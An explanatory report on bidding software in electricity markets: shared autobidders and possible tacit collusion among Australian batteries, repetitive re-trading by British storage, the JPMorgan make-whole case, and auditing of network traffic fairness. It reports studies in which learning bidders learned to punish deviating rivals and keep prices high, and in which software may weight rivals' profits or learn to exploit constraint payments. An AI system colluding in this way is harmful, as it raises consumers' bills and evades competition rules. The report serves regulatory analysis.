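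The number of rebids, or revisions to earlier bids, rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). Batteries accounted for 49 million of the 2025 total. Fluence (2026), which sells an autobidder called Mosaic, points out that a small change in a price forecast can alter a battery's plan for the rest of the day, and that the rules require the owner to tell AEMO, the market operator, about the change. This is a good reason not to treat frequent rebidding alone as a sign of trouble.

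### Two products and most of the batteries

Eschenbaum linked 42 of 52 large batteries to 11 software providers, using investor filings, owners' announcements and known bundles of hardware and software. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran 24 of the 42 batteries and about two-thirds of their capacity. Fluence had 63% of the known capacity in New South Wales, while Tesla had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria.

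Batteries that use the same software would bid alike even if each bid were set only to benefit that battery's owner. If the provider's forecast shows that supply will be short in the evening, all the batteries that rely on it raise their offers. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, putting more batteries on one provider's forecast leaves the average price unchanged but makes the price follow scarcity more closely. That alone can raise buyers' bills if they use more electricity in the expensive hours. For example, suppose households use 100 megawatt-hours in a quiet hour and 200 in a busy one. At $100 per megawatt-hour in both hours, they pay $30,000. At $80 in the quiet hour and $120 in the busy one, the average of the two prices is still $100, but they pay $32,000.

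Similar bids therefore don't show that competitors are cooperating. To find out, Eschenbaum looked for profitable bids that batteries had passed up.

### A bid that gains $200 and costs rivals $300

Suppose a battery is selling 20 megawatt-hours over an hour at $150 per megawatt-hour. Its software is holding back another 10, which would be worth $100 each if kept for later. Offering those 10 as well would push the price down to $140. The owner would make $400 more on the 10 than by keeping them, but lose $200 on the original 20, for a net gain of $200. Other companies' batteries on the same software are selling 30 megawatt-hours, and the lower price would cost them $300.

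Software that serves only the owner makes this bid. Software that also counts the rivals' profit, with a weight *λ*, makes it only if

$$200 - 300\lambda > 0$$

so any weight above two-thirds explains why the battery holds the power back. More generally, passing up a bid is consistent with a weight *λ* if

$$\Delta\Pi_{\text{owner}} + \lambda\,\Delta\Pi_{\text{rivals}} \le 0$$

where the rivals are batteries that other firms own but the same software runs. A weight of zero is ordinary competition. With a weight of one, the software treats a dollar of the rivals' profit like a dollar of the owner's.

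Eschenbaum applied this test to 15,882 cases between 4 pm and 10 pm, from April 2025 to February 2026, in which a battery run by Tesla's or Fluence's software offered power just above the going price. The study moved 10%, 25% or 50% of that power down to the going price and re-ran the auction on an open-source copy of AEMO's software, which typically matches the official price to within about five cents. For each re-run, it calculated the change in every battery's profit, including the value of the energy the battery had left. It then chose the weight that minimized the sum of the squared amounts of passed-up profit left unexplained, so large amounts counted most.

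For both products, the estimate was at least 0.75, and usually 1, when the provider ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the going price. Below 30%, no effect of that size appeared, although there was enough data to detect one. Above 70%, too few cases involved more than one owner to test for an effect. These shares exclude gas and hydro plants, so 30% of that battery capacity can be a much smaller share of the evening's electricity supply.

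### Other reasons to hold back power

A battery might pass up an apparently profitable bid because selling has a cost outsiders can't see, from extra wear or a contract, for example. Eschenbaum calculated how large this hidden cost would need to be to explain the results, and compared it with $11 per megawatt-hour, the largest error suggested by checks of the stored-energy estimates. For Tesla, the cost would need to be $16 or $59 at some provider shares, and at others no cost could explain the results. For Fluence, it ranged from $8 to $28. The $8 figure applies to shares of 30% to 40%, so the evidence for Fluence is weakest just above the threshold.

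The test also uses actual prices, which the software didn't know when it made the bid, but this hindsight probably doesn't explain the result. Its effect should be largest for bids made long before the auction, when prices are harder to forecast. The result was strongest for bids revised in the last 15 minutes, when price forecasts are fairly accurate, and disappeared for bids made more than an hour ahead.

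The most informative check is a placebo test. Any extra sale lowers the price for every battery, so a battery that holds back power for some other reason will accidentally keep the price up for rivals on the same software. Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from nearby batteries on different software, matching the real group in number of batteries and capacity. None explained the passed-up bids as well as the real group did. This also counts against the idea that owners were holding back power to raise the price for their other plants, because in that case the placebo groups should have explained the bids about as well.

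The placebo test matches the groups on installed capacity, but not on how much power they were selling at the time. Batteries on the same software bid alike, so they may also sell at the same times. That could give the real group a better fit even if the software did not factor in rivals' profits. A stricter test would also match the groups on current sales.

In the plotted results, giving rivals' profits the best-fitting weight explains no more than about 30% of the squared error left by a model of ordinary competition. Much of the apparent restraint must therefore have other causes, including errors in the model. But when Eschenbaum applied the method to batteries with the same owner, where the correct weight is one, the estimate was about one.

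The study can't show how the software would produce this behaviour, because it uses data on bids, not the software's code. A provider could have built its software to maximise all its clients' combined profits. A forecasting model could also lead to similar behaviour by accident. If a provider's batteries usually sell at the same time, the model may attribute the whole fall in price to each battery's sales, and the software would then hold back too much power.

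Fluence says its customers control their own strategies because they choose the price levels, set limits and can write bids by hand. As evidence, it cites several days of very high prices in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual. But Eschenbaum excluded six days of extreme prices, four of them in June 2025, so Fluence's evidence has little bearing on the ordinary evenings in the test. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software because the calculation is so complex, but has no count of how often they do. Fluence acknowledges that a bid written by hand can look the same as an automated one, so settling how often owners intervene would require the providers' own records.

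### What the restraint costs

Eschenbaum estimates that this behaviour costs consumers about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, $3.1 million from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's. For each case in the range where the test found an effect, the study took the bid that would have gained the owner the most, calculated how much it would have lowered the price, and multiplied that by the region's demand. On average, the price would have fallen by $2.70 per megawatt-hour.

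The estimated cost to all consumers is small for a national market. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* puts the average 2024 revenue of a 100-megawatt battery at $15 million, about three times that cost. Most of the cost is also a transfer from buyers to sellers, which doesn't reduce public welfare.

The figure could be too low, because the study changes one battery's bid at a time, and several batteries selling more at once would cut prices further. The study also assumes that nobody else would change their bids in response, which could make the figure too high. The cost may grow as more batteries are built. Batteries make up 46% of the 64 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid, while those in the study with a known provider total only 6.6 gigawatts.

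Competition matters more as batteries supply more of the evening's power. *Battery operations in electricity markets* models batteries with market power and proves that the total cost of running the system is between 9/8 and 4/3 times the lowest possible cost. In this model, competition greatly reduces the excess cost. If batteries with different owners bid as if they had a single owner, much of that benefit could disappear.

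### The July 2025 disclosure reform

In July 2025, AEMO began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region together held at the last five-minute interval, and how much each battery had held on the previous trading day. Before then, traders had to infer how full their rivals' batteries were from prices, bids and output.

Batteries used their energy better after the reform. Eschenbaum tested a random sample of changes to batteries' energy offers. At least one change would have raised the owner's profit by more than $1 in 21.7% of cases before the reform and 8.8% after it. Batteries also raised their high-priced offers more when stored energy in the region was scarce, and lowered them when it was plentiful, which helps save energy for when it is worth most.

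But bids from batteries on the same software also moved together more closely, relative to those of other pairs. The table shows the average correlation between two batteries' bids over a day, where 1 means the bids moved in perfect step and 0 means they had no relationship.

| Pair of batteries | Level of energy offers, before → after | Timing of rebids, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
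| Same software, different regions | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| Different software, same region | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

The offer levels of same-software pairs in one region stayed about as similar as before, while those of other pairs drifted apart. The timing of rebids converged, including between regions, which suggests that the software updates its clients' bids on a common schedule. The data cover only three months before the reform, so some of these changes could be seasonal.

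Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, had warned about this kind of disclosure. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, an AEMC working paper, advised against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. It is dated July 2024, a year before the reform, but the AEMC did not publish it until September 2025 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*).

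The AEMC paper gives several reasons why the market is vulnerable. Every seller offers the same product, and buyers barely respond to price. Since 2021, companies have competed in 288 settlement periods a day instead of 48, and published forecasts let them see how a rebid would change their rivals' output. In the paper's illustration, every generator holds back 10% of the power in its seven lowest price levels. Each risks only a few sales, and all receive a higher price. Contracts reduce the incentive to do this, because a company that has already sold its power at a fixed price gains little when the market price rises.

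AEMO might be able to keep the reform's benefit while revealing less, for example by publishing only regional totals. But it began publishing the regional and individual figures at the same time, so Eschenbaum's results can't show which of them improved the batteries' bids.

### Simulated bidders that learned to punish

Companies with separate software could also collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level by adapting to one another without any agreement. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether learning software would do this in a simulated market.

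The market has four generators and seven locations joined by power lines. For each generator, a reinforcement-learning program sets how steeply the asking price rises with output. It uses the generator's own past bids, output and profits, and past prices at every location, but has no access to the other generators' bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, which were combinations of three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in generators' costs, and power lines with or without limits. Each version ran for 100,000 auctions.

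Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines had limits. That doesn't prove collusion, because full power lines can give generators market power anyway. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked the three versions that looked most informative and applied three criteria:

1. **Punishment.** When one generator starts bidding for immediate profit, the others cut their prices, which reduces its profit, and later return to their old bids.
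2. **Dependence on foresight.** Collusion becomes harder to sustain if the programs have little memory and care little about future profits.
3. **Temptation.** A generator could raise its profit at once by changing its bid, but would end up with less after the others responded.

By their assessment, two versions with low demand met all three criteria, and the third, with medium demand, met none. In one of the low-demand versions, all three competitors punished the generator that deviated. In the other, two competitors did, while the third left its bids almost unchanged and let the other two bear the cost of the punishment.

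The second criterion gave a mixed result. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected prices to fall when the programs lost their memory and foresight, but bids did not consistently fall. The punishment did disappear, which they count as evidence of collusion. However, they also conclude that limits on the power lines partly caused the high prices, so some of the markup would have remained without any collusion.

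This shows that learning software can develop a pattern of punishment that nobody programmed, but not how often this would happen in a real market. The simulation adapts a network that earlier researchers designed to allow strong collusion, and it keeps demand constant. During training, part of each program could also use joint information about the market, although the programs bid separately afterwards. That is closer to one provider training software for four clients than to four companies working alone.

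The result is also weak evidence about Mosaic, because Mosaic, according to Fluence, uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimises bids within fixed rules, whereas such simulations use reinforcement learning. But pricing software has raised margins in a real market. The AEMC paper cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted it, and by 29% in areas with only two stations.

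### The regulator's report on the same market

The AER report is more reassuring. Wholesale prices in 2025 were lower than in 2024 at all times of day, and new batteries helped lower evening prices. The largest companies' share of generation fell as new owners entered the market. The regulator's analysis did not indicate sustained market power across the market, and most bidding seemed consistent with costs and supply.

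This is all consistent with Eschenbaum, because new batteries can lower prices overall even if shared software keeps prices in some evening auctions a few dollars higher than they would otherwise be. The AER also applies a different standard from Eschenbaum's. The law requires it to consider whether market power is sustained, and brief episodes aren't enough to conclude that competition is ineffective. When the AER measures concentration, it groups power plants by owner, so two companies with the same autobidder count as competitors. PJM's test for capping high bids also counts sellers, regardless of whose software they use.

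The AER recognises the risk and says that automation has made companies' conduct harder to assess. It specifically mentions a case in which competitors use the same outside AI system and the system treats their combined capacity as a block. Eschenbaum reports finding similar behaviour.

The regulator also found that owning other power plants can give a company a different reason to hold back a battery's power. It compared two batteries in New South Wales whose owners had no other generation with five whose owners had large portfolios. When supply was tightest, the first group offered 60% of its capacity below the market price, and the second offered only 35%. A company with other plants might keep a battery in reserve in case one of them fails, or it might hold back power to raise the price that all its plants receive.

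This could explain some of what looks like cooperation through software, because Eschenbaum had no data on owners' contracts and counted only their batteries' profits. The placebo test is evidence against this explanation, and geography is too, at least in part. The AER found a similar difference between owners in Victoria but a less evident one in Queensland, and these two states supply 73% of the cases behind the software result. The AER collected companies' contract data, which outside researchers lack, for its 2026 report, so it may be able to repeat the test using that data.

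Others doubt that collusion is likely. In WattClarity, Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power argues that battery owners have different aims, and that an owner who stops colluding can profit. But an owner who leaves the bidding to software may never learn that a more profitable bid was available.

Kelly's stronger argument is that autobidders let small companies compete without paying for a trading floor. Fluence expects newcomers to control about 40% of large-battery capacity by the end of 2027. Restricting the software could therefore protect the big generators that batteries are starting to displace. Still, if most newcomers use the same two products, there will be fewer independent bidders than owners.

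### Laws on shared pricing software

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force from 1 January 2026, changed the state's competition law to address shared pricing software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

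The definition seems broad enough to include an autobidder that uses rivals' bids, since it isn't limited to confidential data. But a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. In the invented example, each battery owner could have signed up with the provider without knowing its other clients, and the software could still have passed up the $200 bid. A defendant in California might also argue that federal regulation of wholesale electricity takes precedence over state law.

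Australian law has a similar gap. The AEMC paper cites a 2021 article by the legal scholar J. Chan, who argues that the country's competition law doesn't prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. It is unclear whether the bans on cartels, concerted practices and misuse of market power apply, and no court had tested them on algorithmic pricing. Chan proposes letting courts use economic analysis to find a concerted practice if a company knew of the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. Courts could then use a result like Eschenbaum's as evidence.

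The electricity rules ban false or misleading bids and require a reason for every rebid. However, the AEMC paper notes that companies may rebid based on beliefs they actually hold, even unreasonable ones. A government proposal would strengthen the law on energy market misconduct. In its response, *Submission to DCCEEW consultation paper on Strengthening the PEMM provisions* (2026), the Australian consumer advocacy group JEC says the same market outcome can look like normal business or like manipulation to an outsider. Fluence opposes extending the law to bidding systems, partly because collusion is already illegal. That argument addresses explicit agreements, but not software that protects rivals' profits without one.

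The regulator has addressed this most directly in guidance. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) says that companies should ensure that bids made through an outside provider are independent and reflect their own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. Software that gave full weight to rivals' profits would not meet this standard, but the bulletin has no legal force. A provider can be liable for its part in a client's breach of the electricity rules, but it isn't clear that giving weight to rivals' profits breaches them.

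The AER also suggests that companies keep logs of the data, decision logic and output behind each automated bid. The AER could use these logs to check whether one client's information had influenced another's bids. It could also test the software by running it twice on the same battery and market data, changing only whether the neighbouring batteries were listed as clients. If the bids changed, the software would be treating clients differently from other competitors. This test could still miss a forecasting model that had learned from years of its clients' past bids to hold back power.

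## Whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the market rules

Eschenbaum's results suggest that shared software makes rival batteries protect each other's profits, which would be a reason to correct the software. In a British case, the fault seems to lie in the market rules. Batteries and other storage plants in Britain can sell the same stored energy several times in one day without delivering it, which raises other people's bills but breaks no rule. A regulator that corrected the controllers when the fault lay in the prices they respond to, or the reverse, would leave most of the harm in place.

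### Selling the same energy again

Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, but its power lines can't always carry electricity to where people need it. On a windy day, Scotland may produce more power than it can use or send to England while the national price is £60 per megawatt-hour. A Scottish battery can earn that £60 by selling power into an area that already has too much.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which keeps the British grid in balance, corrects such plans one half-hour at a time. Companies that run large batteries or power plants tell NESO how much they expect each one to produce and set a price for producing less. The plans become final an hour before the half-hour starts. If they would overload a line, NESO reduces output on one side of the line and buys replacement power on the other. Battery companies often pay NESO to have their output reduced, because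 they keep energy that they can sell later.

*Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), a paper from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, explains the sequence of transactions. In a hypothetical half-hour, a 50-megawatt battery behind a transmission constraint sells 25 megawatt-hours at £60 per megawatt-hour. NESO turns down the battery's output, and the battery pays NESO £50 per megawatt-hour. NESO then buys 25 megawatt-hours at £110 per megawatt-hour from a gas plant on the other side of the constraint.

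$$\text{battery keeps } 25 \times (60 - 50) = £250 \qquad \text{system pays } 25 \times (110 - 50) = £1{,}500$$

The battery also keeps its energy, so its operator can sell the same 25 megawatt-hours for a later half-hour or skip a planned charge. If the line is still full, NESO has to turn the battery down again. After eight such half-hours, the operator of a 100 megawatt-hour battery has sold 200 megawatt-hours, delivered none of them and made £2,000, while the system has paid £12,000.

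### How much it costs

NESO estimates that repetitive re-trading cost £64 million in the financial year 2024/25 and £99 million in 2025/26. It can't observe why a storage plant changed its plans, so it looks for a pattern. It counts a half-hour in which it turned down a plant that was due to export, if it had already turned that plant down within the previous 12 hours and the plant had then increased its planned output for that half-hour.

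NESO then takes the smaller of the increase in planned output and the amount it turned down. It multiplies this by the average price of replacement power, less what the plant paid. If the battery in the example had added 20 megawatt-hours to its plan and NESO had turned down 25, the method would count 20, at a cost of £1,200.

The method wrongly counts plants that raised their output for an unrelated reason, such as a new price forecast, but leaves out energy that plants sell again more than 12 hours later. It also does not account for extra sales by storage lowering the wholesale price. NESO's estimates have varied widely. Ofgem's March consultation, *Long Duration Electricity Storage* (2026), quotes an earlier NESO figure of £136.3 million for the year to October 2025, while NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026) gives a range of £58.2 million to £97.9 million for the calendar year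 2025.

Managing overloaded lines cost about £1.7 billion in 2024/25. Re-trading accounted for less than 4% of that, even by the highest estimate of £64 million.

### Mostly pumped water

Pumped storage plants, which pump water uphill and later release it through turbines, caused about 80% of the cost over the two years. Ofgem says that re-trading is not new and that NESO has turned down large amounts of storage behind constraints for many years.

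The battery share has grown from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026. Ofgem attributes this to more and larger batteries behind constraints. Algorithms generally set batteries' prices and schedules, with varying amounts of human involvement.

Batteries that NESO pays to provide grid services, such as helping to keep the grid's frequency stable, accounted for 77% of the battery share. Their contracts penalise them if their charge leaves a certain range. If NESO stops one from discharging, it may be left too full and have to plan another discharge, whatever the price. NESO's contracts can therefore lead to sales that NESO then pays to reverse. However, the 77% figure doesn't prove that the contracts caused the re-trading, because Ofgem doesn't say what share of all batteries behind constraints have them.

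Batteries without such contracts caused 23% of the remaining 20% of the cost, or roughly 5% of the total. This makes it hard to blame battery algorithms for the problem. A person with a reservoir and a list of national prices would have the same reason to sell, and NESO describes the cycle as "a rational response, not malicious behaviour". Algorithms may still make the problem worse by re-selling energy when a human trader wouldn't bother. Ofgem's figures can't rule this out, because they don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

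### The limits on bids and schedules

Britain's Transmission Constraint Licence Condition bars licensed generators from gaining an excessive benefit when NESO tells them to produce less because of a transmission constraint. Ofgem expects a battery operator's bid, the price it names for producing less, to reflect the value of the energy the battery keeps. If the operator in the example expects to sell that energy later for £60 per megawatt-hour and pays NESO only £50, it makes a profit of £10 per megawatt-hour. It must base the expected price on the average of its forecasts, because the lowest forecast would understate its gain.

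The condition allows a reasonable profit but sets no fixed limit. Ofgem checks whether the total profit from these bids is significantly greater than it would have been without the constraint. Suppose NESO would normally turn a battery down by 50 megawatt-hours a day at a profit of £10 per megawatt-hour, or £500 a day. If a constraint raises the volume to 250 megawatt-hours, the battery's profit should fall to about £2 per megawatt-hour, keeping the daily total near £500.

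The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for users of the network, also requires each plant to give NESO its best estimate of what it will produce. A battery must not say it will export if it doesn't intend to or doesn't have the energy. Doing so would probably also break the ban on market manipulation in REMIT, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. But these rules don't prevent ordinary re-trading. NESO's *Constraints Collaboration Project webinar* (2026) explains that the battery can deliver what it sells because NESO stopped it from using the energy earlier.

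A company also must not schedule exports that would otherwise be uneconomic so that it can worsen a constraint and profit from the payments. Ofgem applies this rule to software and says companies should have safeguards to stop their algorithms from moving exports to periods when NESO is more likely to reduce them.

For example, suppose a battery can sell at five o'clock for £60 or at seven for £63. There is an 80% chance that NESO will turn it down at five and no chance at seven. Software that ignores the constraint will choose seven. But if the battery pays only £50 when NESO turns it down, it can keep £10 from the first sale and then sell the energy again at seven, making £73 in total. The expected income from choosing five is

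$$0.8 \times £73 + 0.2 \times £60 = £70.40$$

per megawatt-hour, so software that counts the payments will choose five. Software that learns from past revenue could find this strategy without anyone intending it. A regulator could check for this by running the software twice, as in the test for shared bidding software, the second time with the profit from these bids set to zero.

Strict enforcement of the licence condition would also remove the incentive to choose five o'clock. If the battery had to pay back the full £63 value of its energy, it would make £60 from choosing five whether or not NESO turned it down, so it would choose seven. But Ofgem allows some profit, and in this example allowing more than £3.75 per megawatt-hour would make five o'clock the better choice again.

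### Why compliance would not end it

Ofgem thinks that re-trading would continue even if every company complied fully with the licence condition. In the first example, suppose the battery pays back the full £60, so it makes no profit from being turned down. The system still pays

$$25 \times (110 - 60) = £1{,}250$$

which is five-sixths of the original cost. Most of the money pays for the gas plant, and a limit on the battery's bid can't change that. The battery also still has a reason to sell its energy again while the national price is positive. Ofgem therefore concludes that neither the condition nor an expanded version of it can solve the problem by itself.

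An operator could instead program its battery not to sell behind a full line, but it would lose income while competitors kept selling. It would also need to know in advance which lines would be full. NESO considered publishing more of this information a day ahead, but noted that companies would have no financial incentive to use the information to avoid constraints, and that some could use it to manipulate the constraints.

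For some storage plants, holding back could conflict with the licence. Ofgem is setting up a scheme for long-duration storage in which consumers top up a plant's revenue if it falls below a floor. Its March draft of the licence required owners to make reasonable efforts to maximise revenue, partly to stop them from lowering their income to collect the top-up. Ofgem was also asking at the time what to do about re-trading.

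The same consultation asked whether Ofgem should set a standard for the algorithms that run these plants. Fifteen of 21 respondents disagreed. In July, Ofgem's *Long duration electricity storage draft special licence conditions* (2026) provisionally rejected a special standard as disproportionate and likely to expose commercial secrets. It also declined to add a rule on re-trading for this group alone, because wider market reforms were already under way.

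### Changing whom NESO turns down

NESO considered 16 main options with the industry. Its preferred short-term change, option 3A, is to turn down generators such as wind farms before reducing exports from storage. A battery behind a constraint would then normally deliver the energy it sold, so it could not sell the same energy again.

In the example, a full battery would export 25 megawatt-hours in each of four half-hours, and NESO would turn down the same amount of wind. If the wind farm charged £60 per megawatt-hour to make up for lost subsidy, NESO would pay £4,250 per half-hour including replacement gas, or £17,000 in total, compared with £1,500 per half-hour under the current system. Option 3A would therefore save money only if the constraint lasted at least 12 half-hours.

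NESO argues that most of what a wind farm charges is subsidy that consumers would have paid anyway. If the whole charge were such subsidy, the real extra cost of option 3A in the example would fall to £11,000, and the change would save money after eight half-hours. The benefit of the change depends heavily on how long constraints last, and Ofgem says they often last for hours or even days.

Modo Energy, which sells data on battery markets, disputes NESO's accounting in *Constraints retrading* (2026). It estimates that Scottish batteries saved consumers about £30 million between December 2024 and April 2026, after counting their effect on wholesale prices and the wind energy they stored, and that option 3A would leave only £11 million of this benefit. But pumped storage caused 78% of the replacement cost in Modo Energy's own figures, so a saving from batteries doesn't show that re-trading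 as a whole benefits consumers.

Much of the benefit that Modo Energy counts comes from charging batteries with surplus wind power. Another option, 3AA, would preserve this. NESO would turn down storage exports last, as in option 3A, but could still pay battery operators to charge. Modo Energy values the difference between the two options at about £68 million over 18 months. NESO expects option 3AA to cost consumers more, because the licence condition doesn't limit the price battery operators can ask for charging. It also thinks that low wholesale prices would lead operators to charge their batteries on windy days anyway. Modo Energy replies that the national price often stays too high for this when only Scotland has a surplus.

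The Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, opposes option 3A and wants a lasting market-based solution. According to Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), the network's members prefer a reserve market, in which NESO would pay storage plants in advance to be available during constraints and follow its instructions. NESO is also considering a limit of one cycle per constraint period, which would stop a battery from being paid repeatedly for the same capacity. NESO expects these longer-term options to take one to two years.

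### One national price or several

A local price would address the cause more directly. When the lines out of Scotland are full, an extra megawatt-hour there only displaces wind power, so a local price might fall to £5 while the English price stays at £70. With the same objective, the software would then have the battery in the example buy 25 megawatt-hours at £5 instead of selling 25 at £60. The battery would store wind energy that would otherwise be wasted, and NESO would have no sale to reverse.

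After a three-year review, the British government decided in July 2025 not to divide the country into electricity price zones. Supporters of zones, including the energy supplier Octopus Energy, argued that local prices would encourage companies to build and use power plants and batteries in better places. Opponents, including many wind developers, argued that uncertainty about future prices would make new projects more expensive to finance. Many people also considered it unfair that electricity would cost more in some regions than in others.

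Re-trading strengthens the case for local prices but can't settle the argument. If zones raised the annual cost of financing £50 billion of new projects by one percentage point, that would add £500 million a year, about five times NESO's latest estimate for re-trading. But local prices could also reduce some of the much larger cost of managing overloaded lines. Scottish Renewables, an industry body, complains that the review's cost-benefit analysis was opaque about its assumptions.

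The government is now pursuing what it calls reformed national pricing, which keeps the single price but changes the rules around it. NESO could, for example, schedule storage over longer periods to fit the limits of the network. NESO says that efficient scheduling from the start would be among the most effective ways to address re-trading but would take years to introduce. The Electricity Storage Network opposes central dispatch because it thinks a battery's operator or optimiser is best placed to decide when to run it.

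### The JPMorgan settlement

People can exploit a bad market rule without help from an algorithm. In July 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle a case brought by FERC, the US energy regulator. FERC's investigators found that the subsidiary's traders had used 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012 to collect payments from grid operators. The company accepted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

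Many of the payments were make-whole payments, which cover a plant's costs when the system operator schedules it but the market price is too low to cover them. They give owners a reason to keep available any plants the grid may need. The traders offered power from expensive plants at very low prices so that the system operators' software would schedule those plants, then collected the payments. California's rules let owners register some costs at up to twice their estimated level.

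Suppose a plant costs $10,000 to run for a day, but its owner has registered a cost of $20,000. If the plant earns $7,000 from the market, the make-whole payment is $13,000. The owner makes a $10,000 profit on a plant that would have lost $3,000 without the payment.

As in Britain, the payments came from a flaw in the rules. But the JPMorgan traders chose bids that made sense only because of the payments, whereas a British battery may sell just because the national price is high. Ofgem draws a similar line between ordinary re-trading and deliberately worsening a constraint. FERC could also find out what the traders had intended. When applying to work at JPMorgan, one had mentioned discovering a flaw in California's payment rules.

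An autobidder that learned the same strategy from past profits might leave no such evidence. Regulators would find it easier to enforce a duty to test the software and keep records than to prove that someone meant to exploit the rules. Better prices wouldn't remove the need for that duty, because the California and Midwest markets already had local prices when JPMorgan's traders found ways to profit from them.

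## Whether outsiders can hold network operators to fair bandwidth rules

In Australia anyone can look up a battery's bids in the electricity market, and in Europe Uber drivers can demand their trip records. A phone user whose video keeps turning blurry has less information. The cause may be a weak signal, a crowded area, or the mobile company's decision to slow that app. A law that requires fair treatment of traffic therefore depends on people outside the company being able to define fair treatment and check for it.

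### Who gives way

Suppose a network has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow gets *x*, each short flow can get 1 − *x*, and the network delivers 2 − *x* in total.

Engineers often make this choice with a family of objectives called alpha-fairness, which *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012) credits to Mo and Walrand. The network maximises the sum of every flow's utility, where a flow with rate *x* has utility

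$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ne 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \log x$$

A higher *α* gives more priority to the flows that have least. In the two-link network, the best division satisfies

$$x^{-\alpha} = 2(1-x)^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{1+2^{1/\alpha}}$$

| Objective | *α* | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total traffic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
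| Proportional fairness | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Minimum potential delay | 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness | ∞ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

A network that maximises only total throughput gives the long flow nothing, because that flow uses capacity on both links. Proportional fairness, the rule behind most mobile schedulers, sets the rates so that a 30% gain for the long flow would reduce each short flow's rate by 15%. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that minimum potential delay minimises the sum of 1/*x*, where *x* is each flow's rate. This sum is the total time the flows would need to send files of equal size. Max-min fairness gives the worst-off flow as much bandwidth as possible.

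The choice of fairness rule matters more in a mobile network. Suppose that, with the mast to itself, a phone beside it could download at 100 megabits per second and a phone at the edge of coverage could download at 10. Maximising total traffic gives the near phone all of the mast's time. Proportional fairness gives each phone half the time, so they get 50 and 5. Max-min fairness gives both about 9, which reduces the total from the maximum of 100 to 18. A judge couldn't tell from the word "fair" in a statute which of these rules to enforce, and people who live near masts might prefer a different rule from people who don't.

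Outsiders also have difficulty telling which formula an operator uses, because operators can give some flows more weight than others. If proportional fairness gives the long flow double weight, that flow gets 1/2, the same as under max-min fairness. An auditor who measured all three flows at 1/2 couldn't tell whether the operator was protecting the worst-off flow or favouring a particular customer.

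Net neutrality laws mostly avoid this problem. They prohibit an operator from treating traffic differently because of the app or website it comes from, but they don't set how much capacity each user should get. An operator could give a phone at the edge of coverage almost no bandwidth and still comply, as long as it treated all of that phone's apps the same way.

### Comcast and BitTorrent

In 2007 Robb Topolski, a network engineer and a customer of the American cable company Comcast, found that he couldn't share his collection of old barbershop-quartet recordings. He recorded the data passing through his connection and saw reset packets, short messages that tell a computer to end a connection. Comcast's equipment was forging these packets to look as if they came from the people he was sharing files with, in order to interrupt uploads on file-sharing services such as BitTorrent. The Associated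 Press confirmed this in October by trying to share a copy of the King James Bible. Comcast said it was only delaying some uploads to manage congestion.

In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ordered Comcast to stop the interference by the end of the year, but did not fine it. Comcast switched to a system that slowed the heaviest users when their part of the network was congested, whatever they were doing online. It also challenged the order, which a federal appeals court threw out in 2010 because the FCC had not shown that it had authority over Comcast's network management. Outsiders had still found the interference, and publicity had helped to end it.

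Anyone with the right software can save forged packets as evidence, but an operator that slows an app leaves no such evidence, because the result looks like an ordinary bad connection. To detect slowing, a tester needs to know how fast the same traffic would have gone if the network had not recognised it. Glasnost, which *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) lists among the first tools for this, compared BitTorrent transfers with similar ones that contained no BitTorrent data.

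### Replaying Netflix with the bits inverted

Wehe, an app developed at Northeastern University in Boston, extends this idea to video and calls on phones. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. The team recorded the data that an app such as Netflix exchanges with a phone. During a test, the phone and a Wehe server exchange the same data again, with the same packet sizes and timing. They also exchange a copy with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. The copy puts the same load on the network, but equipment that searches for Netflix's name won't find it.

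If the original is slower, something on the route probably slowed it because of its contents. Wehe reports a difference only if the average speeds differ by at least 10%, the gap passes a statistical test and a second pair of replays gives the same result.

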